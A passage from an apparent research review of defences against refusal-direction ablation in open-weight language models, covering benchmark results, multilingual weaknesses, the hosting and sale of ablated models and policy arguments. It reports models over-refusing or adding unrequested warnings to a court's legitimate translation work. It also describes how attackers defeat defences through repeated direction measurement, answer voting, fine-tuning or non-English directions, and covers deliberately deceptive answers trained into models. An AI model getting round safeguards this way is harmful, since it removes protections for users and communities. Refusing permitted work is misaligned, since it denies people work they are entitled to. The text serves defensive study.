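RepBend and circuit breakers are fine-tuning methods that change how a model represents harmful content. Every defence in the table eventually failed on more than half of the prompts. The decoys did make the attack more damaging to the model's general ability. The defended model's conversation score fell from 7.7 to 6.2 out of 10 by the fifth round, while the unprotected model lost only 0.4 points in the round that gave the attacker a 73% success rate. But all eight rounds take 15 to 20 minutes and require no expertise, so the decoys barely delay anyone who knows to repeat the measurement.

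If a layer's decoys have a fixed combined strength, adding more makes each one weaker. Dividing a combined strength B equally among k perpendicular decoys gives each a strength of B/√k, so a combined strength of 30 allows one decoy of 30 or nine of 10. Muhamed and colleagues saw some of this trade-off. Going from one decoy to four raised the success rate of removing a single direction from 10% to 27%, while the success rate of removing sixteen at once fell from 5% to 2%. With eight decoys, however, removing one direction succeeded 14% of the time, so that success rate did not rise steadily with the number of decoys.

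### Wrong answers once refusal is gone

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. It trains the model so that, once refusal is removed, it gives fluent answers that contain a critical error. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong has to check all of them, which takes a lot of time and materials when checking an answer means acting on it.

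Training simulates ablation on the model and rewards falsified answers only while the ablation is applied. When it is not applied, one term preserves the model's original refusals and another keeps its replies to harmless prompts close to the original ones. A further stage samples answers from the ablated model and trains it to prefer the failed answers to the usable ones.

Russinovich used a harmless marker phrase on Qwen3 14B to test whether a model can learn behaviour that appears only after an edit to its weights. A model that learned the phrase under simulated ablation produced it in 0.55% of replies before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. For a model that learned it in the ordinary way, the rate fell from 78.31% before the attack to 0.14% afterwards.

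The defence met its targets on seven of eight models. After ablation, 51% to 90% of those models' answers to unseen hazardous requests contained an error that a judge model rated as fatal to the procedure. The rate was 27 to 84 percentage points higher than in ablated models without the defence. A test that counts only refusals would score the attack as a complete success, because the models comply and sound confident.

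An attacker can ask the same question many times, though, and combine the details on which the answers agree. With 64 answers per prompt, this recovered a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 prompts on Qwen3 14B but 15 of 24 on Qwen3.5 27B. On Qwen3 14B, the errors often agreed with one another too. In a larger test, the attacker kept only the 15 combined answers with decisive votes, and 10 of them had a false critical detail.

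Fine-tuning on another model's answers weakens the defence further. After Russinovich fine-tuned the attacked Qwen3 14B on an uncensored model's answers to 100 harmful prompts, its share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%, compared with 20% for an ablated model that never had the defence. The defence also does not stop attackers who use prompts to get around refusal without editing the model. If the unprotected original is public, attackers can use that instead, so the defence can only protect new releases.

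The size of the effect is uncertain. An expert confirmed 86% of the fatal errors that the judge reported, but also found fatal errors in many answers that the judge had passed, including answers from undefended models. Correcting for this roughly halved the estimated benefit. Deliberate errors also create a safety problem, since a procedure that fails may be more dangerous than one that works. In Russinovich's audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs were judged potentially more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed ones. People who download an edited copy for innocent reasons could receive the same false answers without knowing why.

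### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

Brugere and colleagues propose INSEP, a defence that trains the model until harmful and harmless prompts score about the same along the refusal direction, without changing how the model behaves. This leaves the attacker little difference to measure. Refusal then has to depend on something else in the activations.

The method starts from each prompt's score p, the extent of its activation along the difference of averages. The separability of the two groups is

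d = (mean harmful p − mean harmless p)² / (variance of harmful p + variance of harmless p)

The variance measures how widely the scores in a group spread. If harmful prompts average 10, harmless ones average 2 and both groups have a variance of 4, then

d = (10 − 2)² / (4 + 4) = 8

Dividing by the variances prevents the model from lowering d merely by shrinking its activations. Halving every score would cut the gap from 8 to 4 and each variance from 4 to 1, leaving d at 16/2 = 8. d falls only if the averages move closer together or the scores spread out. If the gap shrinks to 1 while the variances stay at 4, d falls to 1/8 = 0.125.

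If scores follow bell curves, a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one with probability Φ(√d), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. That probability is 99.8% when d is 8 and 64% when d is 0.125, compared with 50% by chance.

A model could also reduce d by ceasing to distinguish harmful requests at all, which would destroy its refusals along with the direction. INSEP therefore minimises d together with three terms that preserve behaviour:

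L = λ₁·d/d₀ + λ₂·R + λ₃·C + λ₄·P

Here d₀ is the separability before training, and the λs are weights. R is the error in reproducing the original model's refusals of harmful prompts, and C is the error in reproducing its answers to harmless ones. P is the error in refusing when the reply already begins with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", so reducing P protects against prefilling. Training changes only a small set of added parameters. R and C use the original model's own replies, so the developer adds nothing new to its refusals.

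At each step, INSEP draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and trains on the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, so training keeps targeting the separation that remains. It also remeasures the refusal direction each time, as an attacker would.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the chance that a harmful prompt outscored a harmless one along the attacker's direction fell from 99.7% to 48.8%. But the two groups remained 99.9% separable along a different direction, which also takes account of how the activations spread. Removing this second direction barely helped an attacker, so a direction can distinguish harmful requests almost perfectly without controlling whether the model refuses them. The harm score after removal was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.395 when Brugere and colleagues removed the corresponding direction from the unprotected model.

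### Seven defences, five attacks and eight models

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences against five attacks, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights: standard ablation, a variant that also shifts the activations by a constant, one that removes several local directions, and an automated search over many edits. The fifth is prefilling. To see how much the results varied by chance, the team trained each defence three times and repeated most of the weight edits three times on each trained model.

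A classifier scored how far the replies complied with harmful requests. On Qwen 2.5 7B, standard ablation gave a harm score of 0.801 without a defence and 0.052 with INSEP. The automated search, the strongest attack on that model, gave 0.847 without a defence and 0.171 with INSEP. The 0.171 is an average over three training runs. Another three runs with the same method averaged 0.076, so the figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

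The next table gives averages over the eight models. The composite score, explained below, combines safety with usefulness, and higher is better. The last column shows the results if the attacker uses the most successful of the five attacks on each model.

| Defence | Mean harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
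| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

ART simulates ablation during training. LAT trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations, and Booster protects against harmful fine-tuning. AMRA replaces the activations that carry refusal with random substitutes and adjusts the later parts of the network to use them.

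How well several of these defences work depends heavily on the model. In Muhamed and colleagues' experiments, circuit breakers cut the success of standard ablation on Llama 3 8B to about 1%. In the benchmark by Brugere and colleagues, however, Qwen 2.5 7B still had a harm score of 0.797 with circuit breakers. ReFAT did worse on average than no defence. Brugere and colleagues had to rebuild ReFAT, ART and AMRA from the papers that described them, so some of the poor results may be due to the rebuilding. Even so, a developer can't assume that a defence that protects one model will protect another.

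### Why low harm can mean a broken model

AMRA has the second-lowest harm in the table and the lowest composite score. A model that produces gibberish or ignores the question gives no harmful answers, so a harm score alone would rank it among the safest. Brugere and colleagues therefore multiply safety by usefulness:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, share of knowledge score kept)

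Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. Taking the lowest of the three behaviour scores prevents a strength in one from hiding a failure in another. On Qwen 2.5 7B the calculation gives

- INSEP: 0.925 × 0.936 × 1 = 0.87
- AMRA: 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.848 = 0.42
- no defence: 0.496 × 0.949 × 1 = 0.47

AMRA was slightly safer than INSEP by the harm score, but only 53% of its replies addressed the question. On Gemma 2 2B, its harm score was 0.007 and 17% of its replies were direct. One AMRA model repeated fragments of a document heading when asked about a prank document.

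AMRA left nearly all replies direct on only two of the seven models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. Mean harm fell from 0.60 to 0.39 on the Llama model and from 0.73 to 0.54 on the Mistral model. On the other five, much of AMRA's apparent safety came from damage to the models. Its developer had tested it on two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, so it may work better on those.

The same thing can happen during an attack. In Muhamed and colleagues' eight-round test, ReFAT kept the attack success rate below 10% for six rounds. But the model's conversation score had already dropped from 7.4 to 2.5 after the first round, which left the model of little use to an attacker.

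INSEP performs worse when either of two terms is removed. When Brugere and colleagues left out the term that preserves answers to harmless prompts, harm stayed low, but the composite score on Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 0.88 to 0.49. Without the separability term, the composite score fell to 0.71, and standard ablation again produced a harm score of 0.38.

### What an attacker could still try

The ablation attacks in the benchmark measure their directions on the defended model, as a real attacker would. They don't include the repeated rounds that wore down the decoys. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they also didn't test an attacker who optimises a refusal direction directly, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. Such an attack doesn't depend on the difference of averages that INSEP suppresses, so it may well be the most important missing test.

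A simpler adaptation, in which the attacker chooses among prompt positions, also has some effect. INSEP trains on activations at one position in the prompt. When the attacker could choose from five on Llama 3.2 1B, the worst-case harm score reached 0.328. Training on all five lowered the score to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps.

INSEP offers no protection against fine-tuning. After 100 steps of harmful training, Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. The other six defences were also within 0.07 of the unprotected model. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the main benchmark for this reason, but an attacker with the weights can still use it. A high composite score therefore means that a defence resists edits that take little effort, but a person willing to collect harmful examples and run a short training job can get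 around it.

INSEP's results also varied between models. Its mean harm was 0.29 on Mistral 7B, and on Phi-4 it refused 22% of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, compared with 10% for the original model. Its lead over the other defences may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the team mostly ran those defences at their published settings. Searching 100 configurations of circuit breakers on Qwen 2.5 7B raised their best composite score from 0.46 to 0.76, still below the 0.86 that INSEP reached without any search.

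The attackers' prompts came mostly from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts, which could make the defence look better than it is. When Llama 3.2 1B was tested with an unrelated collection, also in English, the two groups became somewhat easier to distinguish along the attacker's direction (65%), but the harm score was only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the unprotected model.

### Whether English training protects other languages

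None of the papers on INSEP, the decoys and *Fool's Gold* reports a test in a language other than English. The INSEP team translated some harmful prompts into Chinese, Arabic or Japanese and back for its training data, but trained the model on the resulting English paraphrases, not the translations. The survey by Brugere and colleagues covers eight earlier defences, including extended refusal and DeepRefusal. The only multilingual attack it lists was against circuit breakers, and that attack used prompts without editing the model.

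Some protection probably carries over to other languages. Ablating refusal directions computed from English removes refusals in many languages, apparently because later layers respond to a signal the languages share. If INSEP moves refusal away from that signal, it may do so for Thai and German too, which would make directions computed from those languages equally useless. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that retraining an ablated Llama on English refusals also made it safer in other European languages, although partly by making it switch languages.

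But INSEP could also change only how the model handles English. Its training makes harmful and harmless English prompts less separable and rewards English refusals, and neither goal requires any change to Thai. Harmful and harmless Thai prompts might remain far apart along the old direction, and Thai refusals might still depend on it. An attacker could then compute a direction from Thai prompts, use it to remove the Thai refusals, ask harmful questions in Thai and translate the answers. Tests in English would not detect this weakness.

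Worse, the defence might make the model refuse less in other languages than it did originally, even before anyone attacks it. If English training shrinks the shared signal, it shrinks it for Thai too, but the term that preserves refusals covers only those in English.

Decoys should partly work in other languages, since they respond to any activation that extends along the refusal direction, but their effect would be weaker where the signal is weaker. Kompella and Mahajan's measurements on Sarvam-30B imply that harmful prompts in Indian languages shift activations along the English direction a little over half as far as English ones do. The decoy's push grows with roughly the square of this shift, so at 55% of the English signal it would be about 30% as strong as in English. In the toy example, the difference (3, 30) would become (1.65, 9.1), and its cosine with the refusal direction would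 rise from 0.10 to 0.18, which would still mislead the attacker. At 10% of the English signal, the difference would be (0.3, 0.3), with a cosine of 0.71, and the decoy would hide much less. However, directions from languages with such weak signals are often poor for other reasons, as Ivanova's Bashkir results showed.

The deceptive answers in *Fool's Gold* also generalise to some extent. On Qwen3 14B, 84% of replies to reworded requests were fatally flawed, and the errors also appeared in answers about kinds of harm that were not in the training data. It is harder to guess whether they would appear in Arabic, because the model would have to produce the same sort of plausible error in a language in which it was not trained to do so.

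### A test that would settle it

Researchers could start with a model that refuses reliably in many languages, such as Gemma 2 9B, and train each defence on English prompts alone. Before any attack, they could use the PolyRefuse prompts to measure refusal of both harmful and harmless requests in all fourteen languages. This would show whether a defence had already weakened refusal outside English.

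Next, the researchers would compute directions on the defended model from English, German, Thai and a pool of languages, remove each one separately and retest every language. They would repeat this on the unprotected model and remove random directions as a control. For INSEP, the results for Thai prompts would distinguish the three possibilities.

| Effect of the English training | Thai refusals before the attack | After removing the English direction | After removing the Thai direction |
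|---|---|---|---|
| Protects what the languages share | Unchanged | Mostly intact | Mostly intact |
| Protects only English | Unchanged | Mostly intact | Mostly gone |
| Weakens the shared signal | Fewer | Few | Few |

The column for the Thai direction matters most, because a defence that protects only English could look universal if only the English direction were tested, even in many languages. With 572 prompts per language, each rate has a margin of error of at most about four points, small enough to tell whether refusal is mostly intact or mostly gone. For Yoruba, the share of original refusals that disappeared would again be the fairer measure.

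Refusal rates alone would not be enough, for the same reason that harm scores alone mislead in English. The researchers would also need to check that replies are coherent, address the question and match the prompt's language. For *Fool's Gold* they would need judges who can recognise a wrong answer in Thai. Repeating the measurement several times, each time in a different language, would then test whether an attacker can use one language to find what the defence hides in another.

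If the Thai direction did remove Thai refusals, adding Thai to INSEP's training would be fairly easy. The method preserves the model's own replies, so it needs only translated prompts, not new refusals. This wouldn't work for a language like Tajik, where a developer would first have to teach the model to refuse.

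## Who uses ablated models and what the wider reach adds

New defences can protect only models that developers have not yet released, and thousands of edited copies of earlier models are already circulating. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, in July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

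### Downloads, hosting and sale

An earlier census, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), found 8,608 such repositories. The lower figure for 2026 doesn't show a decline, because the 2025 census also searched for terms such as "roleplay" and "unlock", which match models that haven't been ablated. Neither figure is a count of distinct models, since many repositories hold the same model in a different file format.

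Little is known about who uses ablated models. More than half of the repositories in the census used a format designed for home computers, which suggests that many users run the models privately. The most popular 5% of publishers accounted for over 60% of downloads. Download counts are an imprecise measure of the number of users, because someone who sets up a new machine may download the same model again, and a company may serve thousands of customers from a single download.

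Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an ablated version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that its publisher had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that other ablated models from the same publisher were still available in November, as were several from other publishers that also advertised hacking uses. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only one.

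A policy based on what a model is designed for is hard to apply to ablated models. The edit removes refusals in general, so a model advertised for hacking and one advertised for fiction may be the same file with different descriptions. The developer of one ablation tool told Stokel-Walker that the edit merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Arditi, whose 2024 paper made the method widely known, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether platforms should allow such models.

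Companies also sell access to ablated models. In early September, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI安全擔憂之際* (2026) that a start-up had launched an ablated version of GLM-5.3 for offensive security work and for testing other AI systems. The start-up says its model still won't produce sexual material involving children or text about self-harm. A buyer who serves customers in several languages would have to test those limits in each language, since a filter built around English terms could miss the same request in Polish.

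The ablated version went on sale on 31 August, within days of the release of the original model's weights. On 14 August, Z.ai had announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and would give access only to selected security partners in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This gave defenders a short head start, but whatever Z.ai did to strengthen the model's refusals did not delay an ablated version for long.

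### What the rules require

As of early September 2026, the US federal government had no policy requiring developers to build particular safeguards into their models. In August, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework under which major developers submit new models to safety checks before release, but 商傳媒 reports that it does not cover open-source models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone modify a product and sell the result, so selling an ablated copy does not in itself breach it.

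The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties. This exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

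These duties fall mainly on the original developer. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning rarely comes close to that, and ablation requires almost no computing power. The threshold is a poor measure of how much an edit changes a model's safety, though it makes sense for deciding who has built a substantially new model. A person who publishes an ablated model may still be liable under other laws, such as those on assisting crime.

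### Translating criminal rulings in Switzerland

Some users have good reasons to remove refusals. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries for staff who know the languages and can check the results. Its criminal cases describe rape, child abuse and other violence in detail, and models sometimes refuse to process the text or add warnings. Staff find these interruptions distracting, and a model's comment on how horrific an act was could look like an attempt to influence their view of the case.

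Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, built a test from the court's public rulings. One of the team works at the court. They searched more than 15,000 documents and found 648 long paragraphs containing sexual, violent or obscene terms. Three language models compared these paragraphs in pairs, and the team kept the 100 ranked most severe. Of these, 71 were originally in German and 29 in French. The team used machine translation to produce versions of each in German, French, Italian and English, and varied the task, the output language and the language of the instruction. This produced 5,200 prompts, and every model answered each one three times.

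The five open-weight models they tested behaved very differently. The figures are percentages of replies.

| Model | Refused, summaries | Refused, translations | Added a warning, summaries | Added a warning, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
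| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 26.5 |

Gemma attached warnings to a quarter of its translations, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of translations of the same passages into German. The team chose the most disturbing passages it could find, so refusals must be much rarer in the court's everyday work.

The team then ablated Llama with an automated tool and chose among possible edits using 50 requests that the model had refused, none from the test set. A single edit reduced refusals from 6.8% to zero across all four languages, and warnings from 7.9% to 5.1%. The fall in warnings may be smaller, since the two warning rates in the table for the unedited Llama average only about 6.6%.

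The ablated model did the court's work about as well as the original. Three judge models rated its translations between 0.01 and 0.09 points lower on a five-point scale. Its summaries may have become more accurate. One judge model flagged softened or omitted sensitive details in 12.3% of the original's summaries and 3.7% of the ablated version's. The judge models often differed on what counted as softening, but a manual check also found that the original sometimes omitted crucial facts about the offence.

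Outside the court's tasks, the edit had a much larger effect.

| Test of Llama 3.3 70B | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Avoiding popular falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Attack success rate (HarmBench) | 14.5% | 55.5% |

Wuhrmann and colleagues recommend ablation for this kind of work, and propose keeping the edited model on the court's own computers with restricted access. They did not publish its weights. Ablation makes sense for an institution committed to Llama, but their results also suggest less drastic options. In a smaller experiment, telling the model in one sentence that it was an assistant at the court halved refusals. Qwen3 32B neither refused nor added warnings, so a court free to choose its model might not need to edit one, provided that Qwen's translations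 were good enough. The team didn't compare the models on quality.

### Does removing refusal make harmful work succeed?

Ablation raised Llama's HarmBench score from 14.5% to 55.5%, meaning that a judge considered far more of its output harmful. Another version of the same model, ablated and published by someone else, scored 82.5%. General knowledge hardly changed, so the extra answers probably drew on abilities the model already had.

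A model can comply with a harmful request and still fail to complete the harmful task. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after researchers at Anthropic removed its safeguards. In a separate test of hacking ability, the model had to build a complete attack on a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026).

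Twelve per cent is also not a low figure in this context, because an attacker can try many times and a working attack is easy to recognise. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

Real attempts on the same flaw are not independent, so the true figure would be lower for hard flaws and higher for easy ones. Repetition helps much less where success is hard to recognise, as with instructions for making a dangerous substance.

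An attacker can also divide the work between models, using an uncensored one only for the part that a more capable one would refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* describes a research team that produced basic ransomware with an uncensored model and then improved it with a more capable model whose safeguards were intact.

All this evidence comes from English prompts or from programming, where the language of the request matters less. To measure the added risk in other languages, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after ablation on finished tasks in languages such as Polish or Thai, and have native speakers judge whether the results would work. Ivanova's Belarusian experiment comes closest, but it used an automatic judge to rate whether answers were harmful, which doesn't establish that they would help anyone.

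### What an attacker gains from more languages

The most obvious beneficiaries are people who don't speak English, who can ask an ablated model harmful questions and follow-ups in their own language. Someone running a scam or propaganda campaign can have the model write directly in the targets' language, with local idioms and forms of address that machine translation may get wrong. The model can also hold thousands of conversations at once, and a translation error in any of them could expose the scam or campaign.

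On the other side, an attacker can ask in English and translate the answer, and translation is free and already good in most widely spoken languages. An invented example shows how little the wider reach may then add. Suppose that an ablated model answers 95% of harmful requests, that 80% of its English answers are usable, and that translation preserves 90% of those. Asking in English and translating gives

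0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.68

usable answers per request. Now suppose the attacker wants text in a language that the model writes nearly as well as English, so that 78% of its answers are usable. If ablation also works in that language, asking directly gives 0.95 × 0.78 = 0.74. If it doesn't, and the model still refuses 95% of requests, asking directly gives only 0.05 × 0.78 = 0.04. For an attacker who is willing to translate, the wider reach raises the best available rate only from 0.68 to 0.74. In a language where just 30% of the answers are usable, it adds nothing, because asking directly gives 0.29 and translation is still the better choice.

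But for a person who won't take the extra step, the rate rises from 0.04 to 0.74. The wider reach therefore matters mostly for casual misuse and for people who come across an ablated model in an app without looking for one. A developer who builds a Spanish-language companion app on an ablated model exposes users, including those who are young or in distress, to whatever the model will now say.

Separate safety training in each language would not have been much of a barrier to a determined attacker, who needs only one language in which the model doesn't refuse. Yong and colleagues' attack on GPT-4 had already shown this. The shared refusal signal mainly affects communities that use the model only in their own language, because ablating it removes their protection too.

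Some kinds of misuse hardly depend on ablation. A message saying that a parcel is waiting and a small fee is due looks harmless on its own, so an unedited model may well write it in any language it knows. Refusal matters more when the request reveals the purpose, such as a request for a script to extort money from a named person. Attackers can also remove refusals cheaply by fine-tuning, and in languages such as Tajik, unedited models rarely refuse in the first place.

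In well-protected languages such as Polish, Korean or Arabic, the added risk is probably greatest for misuse that requires a lot of fluent text but little expertise, such as fraud and harassment. For tasks that require rare technical knowledge, such as developing weapons, the model's ability matters more than the language of the question, and a capable attacker would probably find a way to use English.

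### The case for restricting release and hosting

In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do. Anthropic had restricted its own Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of similar abilities. On the browser test, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times out of 410, only six more than GLM-5.3, which could easily be chance. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200.

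Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to hosted models, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. If a model can do serious damage and anyone can easily remove its refusals, then releasing it lets everyone who can run it do that damage. Fasano and colleagues criticise Z.ai for releasing the model "without meaningful safeguards". Stronger refusals would stop simple prompting tricks, but the ablation results suggest that they would not stop someone who edits the weights. Their argument therefore supports withholding the weights of the most capable models, or keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data, more than better refusal training.

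The case for restricting hosting applies even if developers go on releasing weights. Alan Woodward, a computer security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that this is still some way from distributing ready-made models to everyone. Removing popular ablated models from a large platform would not stop a skilled attacker, but it would hinder people who rely on downloads because they can't edit a model themselves. Downloads are concentrated among a few publishers, so a platform could affect much of the traffic by acting on relatively few accounts. Those publishers could move elsewhere, though they would probably have a smaller audience at first.

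### The case for open weights

Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argue that open models are the main counterweight to the few companies that control the most capable systems. Start-ups and universities can use open models without paying those companies' prices. They also cite transparency and privacy, and the Swiss court's use of models on its own computers is an example of the privacy benefit. They warn that US restrictions would push other countries towards Chinese models, which would remain available.

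Their essay has little on people who remove safeguards on purpose, a subject Saxe (2026) addresses in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He agrees that attackers can strip out safety training and fine-tune open models for hacking, which may make these models more useful to them than hosted ones. But he argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can find and fix flaws before release. In his view, skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so defenders have more to gain from better tools. Saxe also points out that AI capable of writing convincing deceptive messages has been widely available for several years without transforming crime.

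In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicted an underground market that would sell access to capable open-weight models, much as criminals already sell malware. He sees this as a reason to give defenders the best models quickly, since attackers will have good ones regardless. The start-up that sells the ablated GLM-5.3 shows that part of this market can operate openly.

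Events in the autumn of 2026 somewhat weakened the case for the optimistic view. Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April, citing the lack of visible damage more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. He returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October. He largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive period of adjustment. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

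The two sides disagree mainly about whether defenders can adapt faster than attackers. In software security, defenders have a fair chance because fixing a flaw protects everyone who installs the update. Fraud and propaganda have no equivalent fix. Banks, platforms and the police have to recognise them in each language, and they often have fewer staff and poorer tools for Khmer or Amharic than for English. Saxe's observation that convincing AI-written text hasn't transformed crime is reassuring, but it comes from a period when models wrote many such languages badly. As models get better at these languages, ablation will remove more of the remaining protection for people they could be used to deceive.
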